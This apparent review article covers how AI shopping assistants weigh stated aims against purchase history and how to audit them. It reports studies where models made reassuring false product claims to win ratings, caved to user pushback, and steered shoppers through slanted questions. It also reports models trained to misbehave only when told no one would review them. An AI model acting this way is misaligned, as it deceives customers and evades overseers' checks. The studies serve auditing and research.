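But training on purchases did little to improve how the model responded to what customers said. Another language model judged whether its new answers fixed the problem revealed by the customer's next message. The share of answers that fixed it rose only from about 55% to 57%. Among the 65 test cases where the customer had complained about an ignored requirement, the share fell from 52% to 45%. That difference is about five cases and may be due to chance, but developers should check for this kind of failure after training on purchases.

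Zhang and colleagues then added a second training stage that uses the customer's next message. One copy of the model is given only the information available to the assistant at the time and writes an answer. Another copy is also given the customer's reaction to the original answer, and estimates how likely each word of the new answer should have been. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. With both stages, the model fixed the problem in 60% of cases overall and in 57% of those with an ignored requirement.

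The judge may have been too lenient. In a published example, a customer wanted only outfits that could arrive that day, and JD.com's assistant listed several due the next day. The trained model's answer included two of the same brands and a claim that everything on its list supported express delivery. The judge counted the problem as solved. If these were the same outfits, the model had learned to make a reassuring claim instead of finding a suitable product.

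### Approval before and after the outcome

A customer's approval has a similar weakness if it comes before they know how the purchase turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers scored what the customer got out of the visit as follows:

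- 0 if they bought nothing
- −1 if they bought something that failed the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid

Someone who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would therefore score 0.8.

The researchers trained some chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the customers' actual results got worse, eventually falling below zero. One chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers trained other chatbots on ratings that the customers gave after finding out whether the product met their requirement, and these chatbots learned to admit when nothing suitable was available.

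The researchers then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (wanted to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

A shop that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer either chatbot.

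According to Liang and colleagues, the difference arises because a rating given before the outcome depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can inflate, whereas a later rating depends on the outcome itself, which the chatbot's words can't change. They argue that this holds even if an AI model only simulates the outcome, as long as the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims.

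The experiment supports letting customers see the outcome before they rate an assistant, but it only measured whether a product met a requirement that the researchers had assigned. Nobody lived with a purchase for three weeks or wondered whether they had asked for the wrong thing. In Ruth's case, this kind of hindsight would reveal that a "healthy" yoghurt was full of sugar, but not whether she was glad to have gone without cola.

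Other recent work uses the words "hindsight" and "regret" even more narrowly. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores an agent's action once the immediate result is visible, such as the page that opened when it clicked on a shirt. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) takes training hints from the user's next reply or a tool's output. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025), regret is the best available product's score minus the recommended product's score. These signals are quick and plentiful, but they come too early to include what the customer thinks after living with the purchase.

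Customers' real verdicts come weeks later and are hard to trace to particular choices. If Ruth answers one question a month, her answer covers four orders of about 30 items each. Customers unhappy enough to leave won't answer at all. Khambatta and colleagues' models of what readers would ideally want offer a quicker substitute, though an ideal stated in advance can be mistaken, as Ruth's hopes for the oats were.

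These weaknesses suggest using each reward for a different purpose. Developers could score the choices a request covers by how well they follow the stated aim, and the choices it leaves open by how well they match past purchases. To check that these two rewards were working, they could later ask a random sample of customers whether they were glad to have what was in their baskets. Adding all the scores together would make the assistant as hard to predict as a weighted rule does.

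### Finding the preferences before the products

In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a reward close to adherence. The agent first has to use old conversations to work out what the user wants, then looks for products. The researchers work for Alibaba's international shopping business and used about 1.3 million products from the retailer Lazada.

The researchers made 1,000 tasks, 800 for training and 200 for testing. For each task, they picked a product and divided its features into those the user wanted and those that didn't matter. A language model wrote a conversation in which the user mentioned the wanted features, and they hid this conversation among dozens of unrelated ones. Half the tasks asked for one product, and the rest asked for several, within a budget and with a voucher to apply.

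The agent works in two stages. It first searches the old conversations, opens the promising ones and lists the preferences it finds. The user can then correct the list, although nobody did so during training. In the second stage, the agent searches for products and opens their pages to check them against the request and the list.

In each stage, the reward is the share of checks that the agent passes. For a single product,

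preference reward = (q + m) / (1 + F)

product reward = (v + q + m) / (2 + F)

where F is the number of features the user wants, m is how many the agent got right, q is 1 if its answer fits the query, and v is 1 if the product is valid. Suppose Ruth's old conversations show that she wants a cereal that is low in sugar and contains no oats, so F is 2. If the agent finds only the sugar preference, its preference reward is (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. If it then picks a valid, relevant cereal that is low in sugar but made of oats, its product reward is (1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75.

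These rewards come only at the end of a stage, so the agent may not learn which step went wrong. Yu and colleagues also score each search or page view by the share of its results that were relevant. If a memory search returns five conversations and one of them contains the preference, the search scores 0.2. They add the average of these scores to the reward, along with a smaller score for format.

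The researchers started with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run with little compute. They fine-tuned it on 2,948 example steps from GPT-4.1 and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | One product | Several products | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 44% | 6% | 25% |
| After fine-tuning | 72% | 31% | 51.5% |
| After rewards for results only | 81% | 38% | 59.5% |
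| After rewards for results and steps | 84% | 43% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5, without this training | 75% | 54% | 64.5% |

Training clearly works, since the small model performs as well as a much larger one from 2025. The evidence for scoring individual steps is weaker, because the four-point difference is only eight of the 200 test tasks.

Separating the stages also seems to help. GPT-5 succeeded on 52.5% of tasks when it did everything in one stage and 64.5% when it used two. Almost all of the gain came from tasks with several products. Telling the model which kinds of preference it had missed or got wrong, without giving the answers, raised success to 70%. Ruth's weekly shop has many products and a budget, so correcting a short list of inferred preferences would probably be worth her time.

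Shopping Companion doesn't handle a request that contradicts the user's history. The researchers had a language model find statements that conflicted with the wanted features, then removed or rewrote them, and two experts checked that none remained. To count as a success, a product must also meet every part of the request and every remembered preference. If Ruth's request ruled out cola and her remembered preferences included it, no basket could pass. The history consists of things users said, so the agent never has to weigh a request against purchases.

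### When a remembered fact should shape the answer

Even when a user's stated preferences and habits don't conflict, an assistant can give worse answers by using everything it knows about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies when people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. The researchers recruited 87 people, who each built a profile from their ChatGPT history and added recent events from their lives. For each of a person's past questions, software retrieved nine memories about them. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the memories and one without, and the person chose between the two answers without being told which was which.

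| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The researchers chose questions where memory made a large difference, so these figures don't represent everyday use. They do suggest that an assistant shouldn't treat personalisation as a benefit in itself.

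The researchers then trained a model to predict each choice. A language model read the comparisons and people's choices in batches of ten and proposed criteria that might explain the choices. After five rounds, it merged the duplicates, leaving 12 criteria in the version the researchers describe. Three concern memory, and the rest concern things like length and layout. Software or a language model scores each comparison on every criterion, mostly by how far the answer with memories differs from the one without.

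The probability that the person prefers the answer with memories is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

Each x is a score, measured in standard deviations from the average, and each w is the weight the model learns for it. The constant b sets the starting point. Training adjusts the weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights. The penalty matters because the researchers used only the comparisons in which someone had called one answer "much better", and there were only 291 of them.

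The table gives the five largest weights. The last column shows how an increase of one standard deviation changes the odds that the person prefers the answer with memories.

| Criterion | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| More headings than the other answer | +0.646 | × 1.91 |
| Longer than the other answer | +0.571 | × 1.77 |
| The memories are relevant to the question | +0.386 | × 1.47 |
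| The evidence justifies its personal assumptions | +0.323 | × 1.38 |
| It assumes more about the user than the question supports | −0.201 | × 0.82 |

Suppose Ruth asks for a quick breakfast. The retrieved memories are one standard deviation more relevant than average, but the answer that uses them is two standard deviations worse on unsupported assumptions, perhaps because it is written for someone on a diet. If b is 0 and everything else is average, the sum is 0.386 − 0.402, so the assumptions slightly outweigh the benefit of the memories and p is just under 50%.

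The model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people it hadn't seen in training. Always picking the answer without memories would have scored 55%, and GPT-5.2 scored 58% when asked to judge. There may not be much room for improvement, since people who faced their clear choices again three days later picked the same answer only 74% of the time.

Developers often use automatic judges as the reward in training. People chose the answer with memories in 45% of these comparisons, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 67% and a standard reward model that could see the memories chose it in 81%. An assistant trained with either of these judges as its reward would learn to bring up the past more often than people want.

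The new model would also be a flawed reward, because its two largest weights are for headings and length. An assistant could raise its score by writing longer answers with more headings. The researchers haven't yet used the model to train an assistant.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also doesn't test requests that contradict a person's history, and its criteria could mislead in such cases. Ruth's 17 orders with cola are highly relevant to a request for less sugar, and they justify assuming that she usually buys cola. An answer could use them to work out what "less" means or to reorder the cola, and neither criterion clearly distinguishes between these uses. Developers could add a criterion for whether the answer uses a memory against the current request, then collect comparisons that contain such conflicts. The same method would estimate how much weight people give the new criterion.

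### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Some developers might hope to avoid all this by inferring from Ruth's purchases what she really wants. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed how a program could attempt this by modelling many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how erratically they act and how strongly they favour the present. The program calculates how likely each of them would be to behave as the real person did, and gives more weight to those with a higher likelihood.

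In their example, someone chooses between a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café, and picks doughnuts two times out of three. A program that ignored temptation would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. Their program accounts for temptation and puts the probability that the person prefers the café at 59%, partly because of the routes taken. The person once took a detour that avoided the doughnut shop, which makes little sense for someone who simply likes doughnuts best. Of 50 people shown the same routes, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, although a sample that small can't rule out an even split.

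The same reasoning works for cola. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to be tempted or contented. If she is tempted, she wants less cola, leaves it out of 80% of her advance orders and buys it on 70% of her trips to the corner shop. If she is contented, she likes cola and doesn't want to cut down, leaves it out of 20% of her advance orders and buys it on 80% of her trips. If the assistant sees her buy cola on three trips, the probability that she is tempted falls to 40%. If it also sees three advance orders without cola, the probability rises to 98%.

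A third possibility is guilty Ruth, who on reflection wants the cola but feels so guilty when she plans ahead that she leaves it out of 80% of her advance orders. She buys it on 70% of her trips. Tempted Ruth behaves identically but wants the opposite, so seeing more orders can't change how likely one is relative to the other. The first calculation depended on assuming that the mistake happens in the corner shop.

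Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a set of preferences, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns preferences into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. Given only her purchases, Ruth might be perfectly rational and love everything she buys, she might hate all of it and always choose the worst option, or she might have no preferences and buy things mechanically.

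More data can't rule out the three odd accounts, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what Ruth would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The odd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, since each needs little more than a list of what she does. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in any sensible account also gives one that is about as simple but has her wanting the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones because it has to specify each of her biases.

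Nobody would seriously think that Ruth hates all her groceries, because we bring assumptions about people to the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and an assistant needs them too. A developer who trains an assistant on purchases has already assumed that purchases show what people want, and would do better to write that assumption down where others can challenge it.

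A stated preference helps because Ruth can comment on her own behaviour. The assistant could ask whether she would rather change her Monday orders or her trips to the corner shop. If tempted Ruth would name the trips 90% of the time and guilty Ruth 30%, then naming the trips raises the probability that she is tempted from 50% to 75%. The proof still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour, and the 90% and 30% are assumptions about how truthfully people answer. But assuming that people usually mean what they say about their aims is more modest than assuming that a developer knows which of their purchases are mistakes.

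### Habits that the assistant created

Purchases are even harder to interpret when the assistant influenced them. Suppose it drafts each weekly basket and includes anything that was in more than half of Ruth's last 20 orders. She keeps cola 90% of the time when it is already in the basket, and adds it 30% of the time when it isn't. If cola was in 17 of her last 20 orders, the assistant will keep including it, and she will buy it in about 18 of every 20. If it was in only six, the assistant will leave it out, and she will buy it in about six of every 20. Ruth can therefore look like a devoted cola drinker or an occasional one depending on her starting history, and either record seems to confirm the assistant's choice.

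Researchers have studied such loops in recommender systems, often in simulations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) finds that systems trained on the results of earlier recommendations make users behave more alike and leave some of them worse off. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) finds that the bias towards popular items grows over time and that the effects are generally stronger for users in the minority group. A household with unusual tastes might therefore find its groceries gradually becoming more like everyone else's.

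Zhang and colleagues used purchases as a reward when training a shopping agent. Every one of those purchases followed a conversation with JD.com's existing assistant, so the new agent partly learned to reproduce what the old one had persuaded people to buy. They call repeated training on such logs a "data flywheel", but it could also reinforce the old assistant's mistakes.

The loop can change what Ruth wants as well as her record. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when they had no strong preference before. If so, a year of default cola could give her a real taste for it. That might even improve the assistant's score, because a taste for cola is easier to satisfy than a wish to eat well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system trying to satisfy inferred preferences can sometimes score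 higher by steering people towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

To limit the damage, the assistant should record how each item got into the basket, including what else was shown and whether a supplier had paid for the item's position on the screen.

| How the cola got there | Value as evidence of Ruth's taste |
|---|---|
| She put it back after the assistant left it out | Very strong |
| She typed it before seeing any suggestions | Strong |
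| She chose it from search results | Fairly strong, allowing for the order of the results |
| She accepted a suggestion or a promotion | Weak |
| The assistant added it and she left it there | Very weak |
| The assistant bought it automatically | None, unless she later says she was glad of it |

A record of this kind shows which purchases followed a suggestion, but not which ones the suggestion caused, because Ruth might have bought the cola anyway. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) proposes treating each recommendation as an intervention and estimating its effect on what the user does. A shop can measure that effect most directly by varying the draft basket at random. If the assistant left cola out of one basket in ten, it might eventually find that Ruth buys it 30% of the time without the suggestion and 90% with it, an effect of 60 percentage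 points.

One basket in ten is only about five a year for a weekly shopper, so the shop would have to combine results from many customers and would learn little about Ruth herself. It should also tell customers about the test and exclude anything they can't do without, such as baby formula.

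## Auditing how an agent settles the conflict

An assistant trained on a sensible rule may still not follow it when shopping, and one basket isn't enough to show whether it does. If Ruth asks for less sugary food and gets sparkling water, the assistant may have followed her request, or the cola may have sold out, or the model may give everyone water. A *paired test* helps rule out the other explanations by changing one fact about the user or the request, keeping the rest the same, and comparing what the assistant does in each case.

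### Four versions of one order

The auditor starts with a set of cases, each with an invented shopper, 20 past orders and a request to fill this week's basket. Each case has four versions, which vary whether the shopper states an aim, such as buying less sugary food, and whether her past orders fit or contradict that aim. The auditor records what kind of basket the assistant builds and whether it asks a question first.

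The auditor also records whether the assistant tells the shopper that her request conflicts with her habits. This needs its own column because the assistant can say so no matter how it resolves the conflict. Cola with no explanation is the worst result for Ruth, since she may assume the assistant has dealt with her request.

Here is what 200 cases might produce, with invented figures.

| Version | Low-sugar basket | Usual sugary basket | Asks first | Mentions the conflict |
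|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the aim, sugary history | 67% | 21% | 12% | 40% |
| States the aim, low-sugar history | 96% | 1% | 3% | No conflict |
| No aim, sugary history | 9% | 88% | 3% | No conflict |
| No aim, low-sugar history | 91% | 5% | 4% | No conflict |

The 67% means little until we compare it with the other rows. Among shoppers with a sugary history, stating the aim raises the share of low-sugar baskets from 9% to 67%, so the assistant clearly responds to the request. But a sugary history lowers the share from 96% to 67% among shoppers who state the aim, so old habits still override or delay the request in many cases.

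In half the cases, the user should have an aim that a model might disapprove of. For example, someone recovering from an illness might ask for richer food after a year of buying salads. Fulay and colleagues found that models asked to serve people's long-term interests often fell back on their own default views. If an assistant follows 90% of requests for less sugar but only 45% of requests for more calories, it is probably applying its own idea of a good diet.

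Further versions can test the rest of the rule, such as whether the agent responds differently to a Friday request for cola when the shopper has a lock. Before running the test, the auditor should write down the expected response to each version and how to score a mixed basket, because it is easy to justify almost any basket afterwards.

Each version needs a fresh account, or the assistant may remember the previous version. Prices and stock should stay the same, and the auditor should repeat each case with the products in a different order. Where the test takes place also matters, because a store's app adds its own instructions, search results and promotions, any of which could change how the assistant settles a conflict. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI product recommendations sends the researchers' own queries straight to a model, rather than using the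 apps that consumers use.

### How many cases are enough

With 200 cases, a rate of 67% has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 200) = 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60.5% to 73.5%. That is precise enough to show that the assistant usually follows the aim, but not to distinguish it from a rival that does so 63% of the time.

Reusing cases makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the store updates its model and the rate falls from 67% to 59%. With a new set of 200 cases, the margin of error on that eight-point drop would be about 9.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With the same cases, the auditor can count how many outcomes changed. If the agent stopped following the aim in 30 cases and started following it in 14, the margin is about 6.4 points, and the drop is probably real.

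The calculation also holds only if the cases are independent. If the auditor made them from only 20 shoppers with ten requests each, results for the same shopper would probably be similar. With a correlation of 0.2 between those results, 200 cases would give only as much precision as about 71 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 6.5 points to nearly 11. Adding shoppers therefore reduces the margin more than adding requests per shopper.

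Models can also answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor has to decide how to count repeats. An assistant that ignores the aim in 20% of attempts will ignore it at least once in three tries 49% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Either figure can be useful, but auditors should state which one they report.

### What happens when the user pushes back

A single request may not show how the assistant behaves when the user argues. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduced GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with what they want now. In one, a person who needs to stick to a budget wants reasons to buy something.

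The test covered one model, Qwen3 235B, over ten turns of pushback. Another copy of the model played the user, who kept insisting on the immediate preference and asking for an easier way. After each turn, GPT-4o mini judged whether the assistant still supported the long-term goal.

The assistant gave in to the user's immediate preference more often as the conversation went on. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that it did so rose by about 40% with each turn. At that rate, an assistant with a 5% chance of giving in on the first turn would have about a 55% chance by the tenth. Telling the assistant about the user's personality and background made no clear difference. It gave in most when the user's arguments drew heavily on personal experience, family and feelings.

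An auditor should therefore include some longer conversations in which the user pushes back, sometimes with a personal reason and sometimes without one. Ruth might just repeat that she wants cola, or she might explain that it is the one thing she looks forward to after a hard shift.

But the result doesn't show how an assistant treats a purchase history, because the user states the immediate preference in the conversation. It also comes from one model talking to a copy of itself. Giving in isn't always a failure either, since a user who says ten times that she wants the cola may have changed her mind, and her personal reasons are relevant to whether she has.

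### What the answer key takes for granted

GoalPref-Bench settles this question in its scoring instructions, which count a response as a failure if it supports the immediate preference, offers an easier alternative that undermines the goal, or stops pushing for the difficult steps. An assistant would probably fail if it reminded Ruth of her goal, heard that she still wanted cola, and added it to the basket. Yet this is how an assistant should treat an ordinary request from someone who hasn't set a lock.

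Other tests favour responses that draw on the user's history. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can use preferences that emerge over many conversations. In the multiple-choice part, a model writes eight possible responses to each request, which differ in whether they complete the task, fit the user's long-term preferences and sound certain. The instructions describe the best response as using the history confidently, "without uncertainty and additional requests".

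That standard is reasonable if the user has asked for a hotel and has already said which chains they like. It is poor when the history conflicts with a new request, because the best response may be to ask whom the cola is for. The lower-scoring responses in Liu and colleagues' test do mostly express vague doubt rather than ask a useful question, and an interactive part of the test lets a simulated user give feedback. But an assistant trained to do well on the multiple-choice part could still learn to act on history without checking.

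*ShopperBench* (Ling, Yuan et al., 2026) avoids the conflict. Its 240 tasks use ten types of shopper, such as a price-conscious planner and a health-conscious explorer. When a language model adapts a task to one of these types, it removes any preferences that don't fit. A price-conscious planner therefore never wants to splurge, and an assistant can score well by treating people as stereotypes.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives preferences from behaviour, using over a million anonymised social media interactions to build profiles of 200 synthetic users. To count as lasting, a preference needs a score of 20 from explicit evidence, such as likes and comments, or 50 from implicit evidence, such as lingering on a post. Each explicit action adds one point and each implicit action adds half a point. This is a sensible way to filter out noise, but if a grocer used a similar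 rule, Ruth's 17 orders with cola would count for far more than her one request for less sugar. The benchmark separately tests whether a system follows users who ask it to change their feed.

The table applies two of these keys to Ruth's case, assuming that her history shows she likes cola, her long-term goal is to eat less sugar, and she hasn't set a lock.

| What the assistant does | PERMA's multiple-choice key | GoalPref-Bench |
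|---|---|---|
| Adds the usual cola without comment | Best response | Fails |
| Adds water without comment | Fails on long-term preferences | Passes |
| Asks whom the cola is for | Probably loses the mark for certainty | Probably passes |
| Adds cola after she insists, and mentions her aim | Probably passes | Probably fails |

A high score on either test could therefore come from an assistant that most users in Ruth's position wouldn't want. Auditors should publish their key and rescore the same responses under at least one other. If an assistant scores well under one key and badly under another, the disagreement is about what the assistant should do, and collecting more cases won't resolve it.

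### Preferences applied where they don't belong

An assistant can also apply a stated preference too broadly. If Ruth orders a birthday cake for a colleague, her preference for low-sugar food probably shouldn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgement with RPEval. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep.

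For each request, the model has to decide whether to ignore a remembered preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models tested did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though they were instructed to consider whether each preference applied. GPT-4.1 was right only 28% of the time in these cases but 96% of the time when the preference should dominate. It seems to treat anything in its memory as relevant.

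Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures for single preferences don't support this very well. GPT-5 scored 12%, lower than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two other ways of misusing memory. In *cross-domain leakage*, a fact from one part of someone's life affects an answer about another, as when memories of school influence medical advice. In *memory-induced sycophancy*, the model agrees with the user's belief when it should answer objectively. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy.

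These rates are a poor guide to how often everyday answers go wrong, because the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts failed. A median of 53% on that measure corresponds to a single-attempt failure rate of at least 22%, and possibly much higher if some cases fail nearly every time.

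The most useful part of PersistBench for a shopping audit is its control, a set of 100 cases where the assistant should use what it remembers. When the assistant received only the memories whose wording closely matched the question, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the share of cases where it failed to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Similarly, a shopping assistant that forgot everything about Ruth would never misuse her history, but it would keep sending her oats.

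An audit therefore needs cases where the agent should apply what it knows about the user and cases where it shouldn't. Ruth's dislike of oats should affect her breakfast order, but her low-sugar aim shouldn't affect her colleague's cake. Neither RPEval nor PersistBench tests purchases, so an auditor would have to write new cases based on the same ideas.

### Whether the seller's interest tips the balance

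A store that follows Ruth's habits also sells more. To tell whether the assistant favors habits or sales, the auditor needs to include some shoppers whose requests would raise their bills, such as someone who usually buys the cheapest food but asks for organic produce. If the assistant follows 85% of the requests that raise the bill but only 55% of those that lower it, the store's interest is a likely explanation, though the auditor should check that the two kinds of request were equally clear and equally easy to meet.

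Sponsored labels are easier to test. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products at a time and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all less likely to pick a product labeled "Sponsored" and more likely to pick one labeled "Overall Pick". So a store could steer an outside agent more effectively by endorsing a product than by honestly labeling it as an advertisement.

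All three models also favoured the top row, and telling them to ignore position didn't help much. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, which is a good reason to repeat an audit whenever the model changes.

Counting how often models choose a product with a sales phrase can hide large differences in how much the phrase is worth. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two closely matched products and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. This price increase is the sentence's *price-equivalent*.

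When GPT-4o chose between headphones at equal prices, it picked the pair with the sentence "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but it stopped favoring that pair once it cost 1.6% more. A claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product led GPT-4o to pick it every time, and offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. Across the six sentences that led GPT-4o to pick the product at least 95% of the time, the price increase each one offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

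The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking because each condition used only six pairs of products, even though the researchers ran over 113,000 trials. A large price-equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. One small model, Nova Micro, still chose some products with a sales phrase when they cost more than twice as much. The researchers therefore tested how each model responded to price alone. They also switched the order of the products, so that a model that always picked the first one would choose each product half the time and appear to have no preference.

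An auditor could use the same method to put a price on Ruth's request. The assistant chooses between her usual cereal and a less sugary one that starts at the same price, and the auditor gradually raises the price of the less sugary one. If the assistant switches back at a premium of 5%, it treats her request as worth about 30 cents on a $6 box. Two assistants that always follow her request at equal prices could switch back at very different premiums.

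A store can also favour a product by choosing which questions to ask. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using simulated shoppers who answered honestly. One AI model asked a question, and another made a recommendation without being told which product was sponsored.

In one example, the sponsored headphones are more comfortable and the rival pair is better on another feature. The assistant doesn't mention that feature and asks only whether the shopper cares more about comfort or battery life. A shopper who cares most about the omitted feature may still answer "comfort", and will then get the sponsored pair.

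With neutral questions, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases. That didn't change when the questioner was told only that the platform would benefit from a sale. When the questioner was told to leave out the rival's main strength, the figure rose to 70%. The shopper ended up with a worse product in 12 cases and a better one in none. This shows that the method can work, but the products were very simple, and the test doesn't show that any store uses it.

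An AI judge checked 20 recommendations that followed a slanted question and found all of them consistent with what the shopper had said. In five, the shopper was still noticeably worse off. The judge detected the bias only when it also assessed whether the question had covered the important trade-off. If the assistant at Ruth's store asks whether she prefers creamy or high-protein yoghurt and never mentions sugar, an auditor who checks only the final basket will miss the omission. The audit has to record both the questions the assistant asked and those it should have asked but didn't.

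Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a prompt of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one) removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models it tested, though harmful sponsored products remained a concern. An auditor should first test the assistant without such a prompt, since most shoppers won't know to use one.

Even a careful audit can miss behaviour that its tests don't trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard ways of drawing out such behaviour failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones. Similarly, a shopping assistant could favour the store's own brands only in the last week of a quarter, and an audit in the first week would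 miss it.

Kane and colleagues could often expose the hidden behaviour by briefly training a small part of each model on examples of it, because models that already had the tendency learned it faster. This method requires permission to train the model, which an outside auditor of a shop is unlikely to have. The auditor can instead test the agent at different times and with unexpected requests, but this is a weaker method.

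### Why simulated shoppers aren't enough

An AI model could play thousands of shoppers at low cost, but the results might not apply to people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Many also rated the assistant more favourably than people did.

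These differences matter a great deal when a request conflicts with a habit. A simulated Ruth might explain at once that she wants less sugar but that her son still needs his cola, while the real Ruth types five words and may accept the wrong basket without complaining. An assistant that copes well with the simulated Ruth could therefore fail with the real one.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. That is larger than the margin of error on 200 cases, so auditors could mistake a change of simulator for a change in the assistant. Simulation was also least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an audit that relied on it could miss the groups that the assistant serves worst.

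Copying particular people doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's Rufus and then created a simulated twin of each. The twins were good at matching whether a person bought something, but they chose the same product only about 2% of the time. Some mismatches may be unimportant, since many of the products may have been similar. Still, an audit of Ruth's assistant depends on which drink she wants, not on whether she buys one.

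Simulated shoppers can still help auditors find obvious faults and compare two versions of an assistant under the same conditions. Auditors should then repeat a sample of the cases with real people. If the results differ, auditors shouldn't use the simulated figures to support any claim about how customers fare.

### What to measure with real users

Once people use the assistant for their own shopping, the auditor can measure how they respond to its choices, but each measure has more than one possible explanation.

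| Measure | Possible sign of trouble | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Ruth takes out the water and puts the cola back | She already has water at home |
| Returns | She sends back a product that the assistant chose | It arrived damaged |
| Withdrawn instructions | She deletes the low-sugar setting a week after saving it | She needed it only for that week |
| Later regret | Three weeks on, she wishes she had ordered something else | The product was bad, whatever the reason for choosing it |

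The comparison is most informative if the store assigns users to different rules at random. For example, half of the users who state an aim could get baskets that follow it, while the other half get baskets that follow their history. The second group may well make fewer edits, because people tend to leave familiar products alone. A store that judged the rules by edits alone would then choose the one that ignored its users' requests. If more of the second group later regretted their orders, that would be evidence for following stated aims.

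An auditor who looks only for regret can also miss persuasion. In the book-choosing experiment from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people who had talked to the persuasive chat agent weren't significantly less likely than other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, according to Li's summary. They may have been happy with the book, or a dollar may have been too little to reveal their doubts.

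Averages can also hide a group that the assistant serves badly. Auditors can look for this by comparing pairs of shoppers who differ only in dialect, age or neighbourhood, and checking whether the assistant follows the same aim equally often for both. If the pairs differ in income, auditors should also check whether the assistant stays within each shopper's budget, since a poorer shopper who asks for healthier food may get a basket she can't afford.

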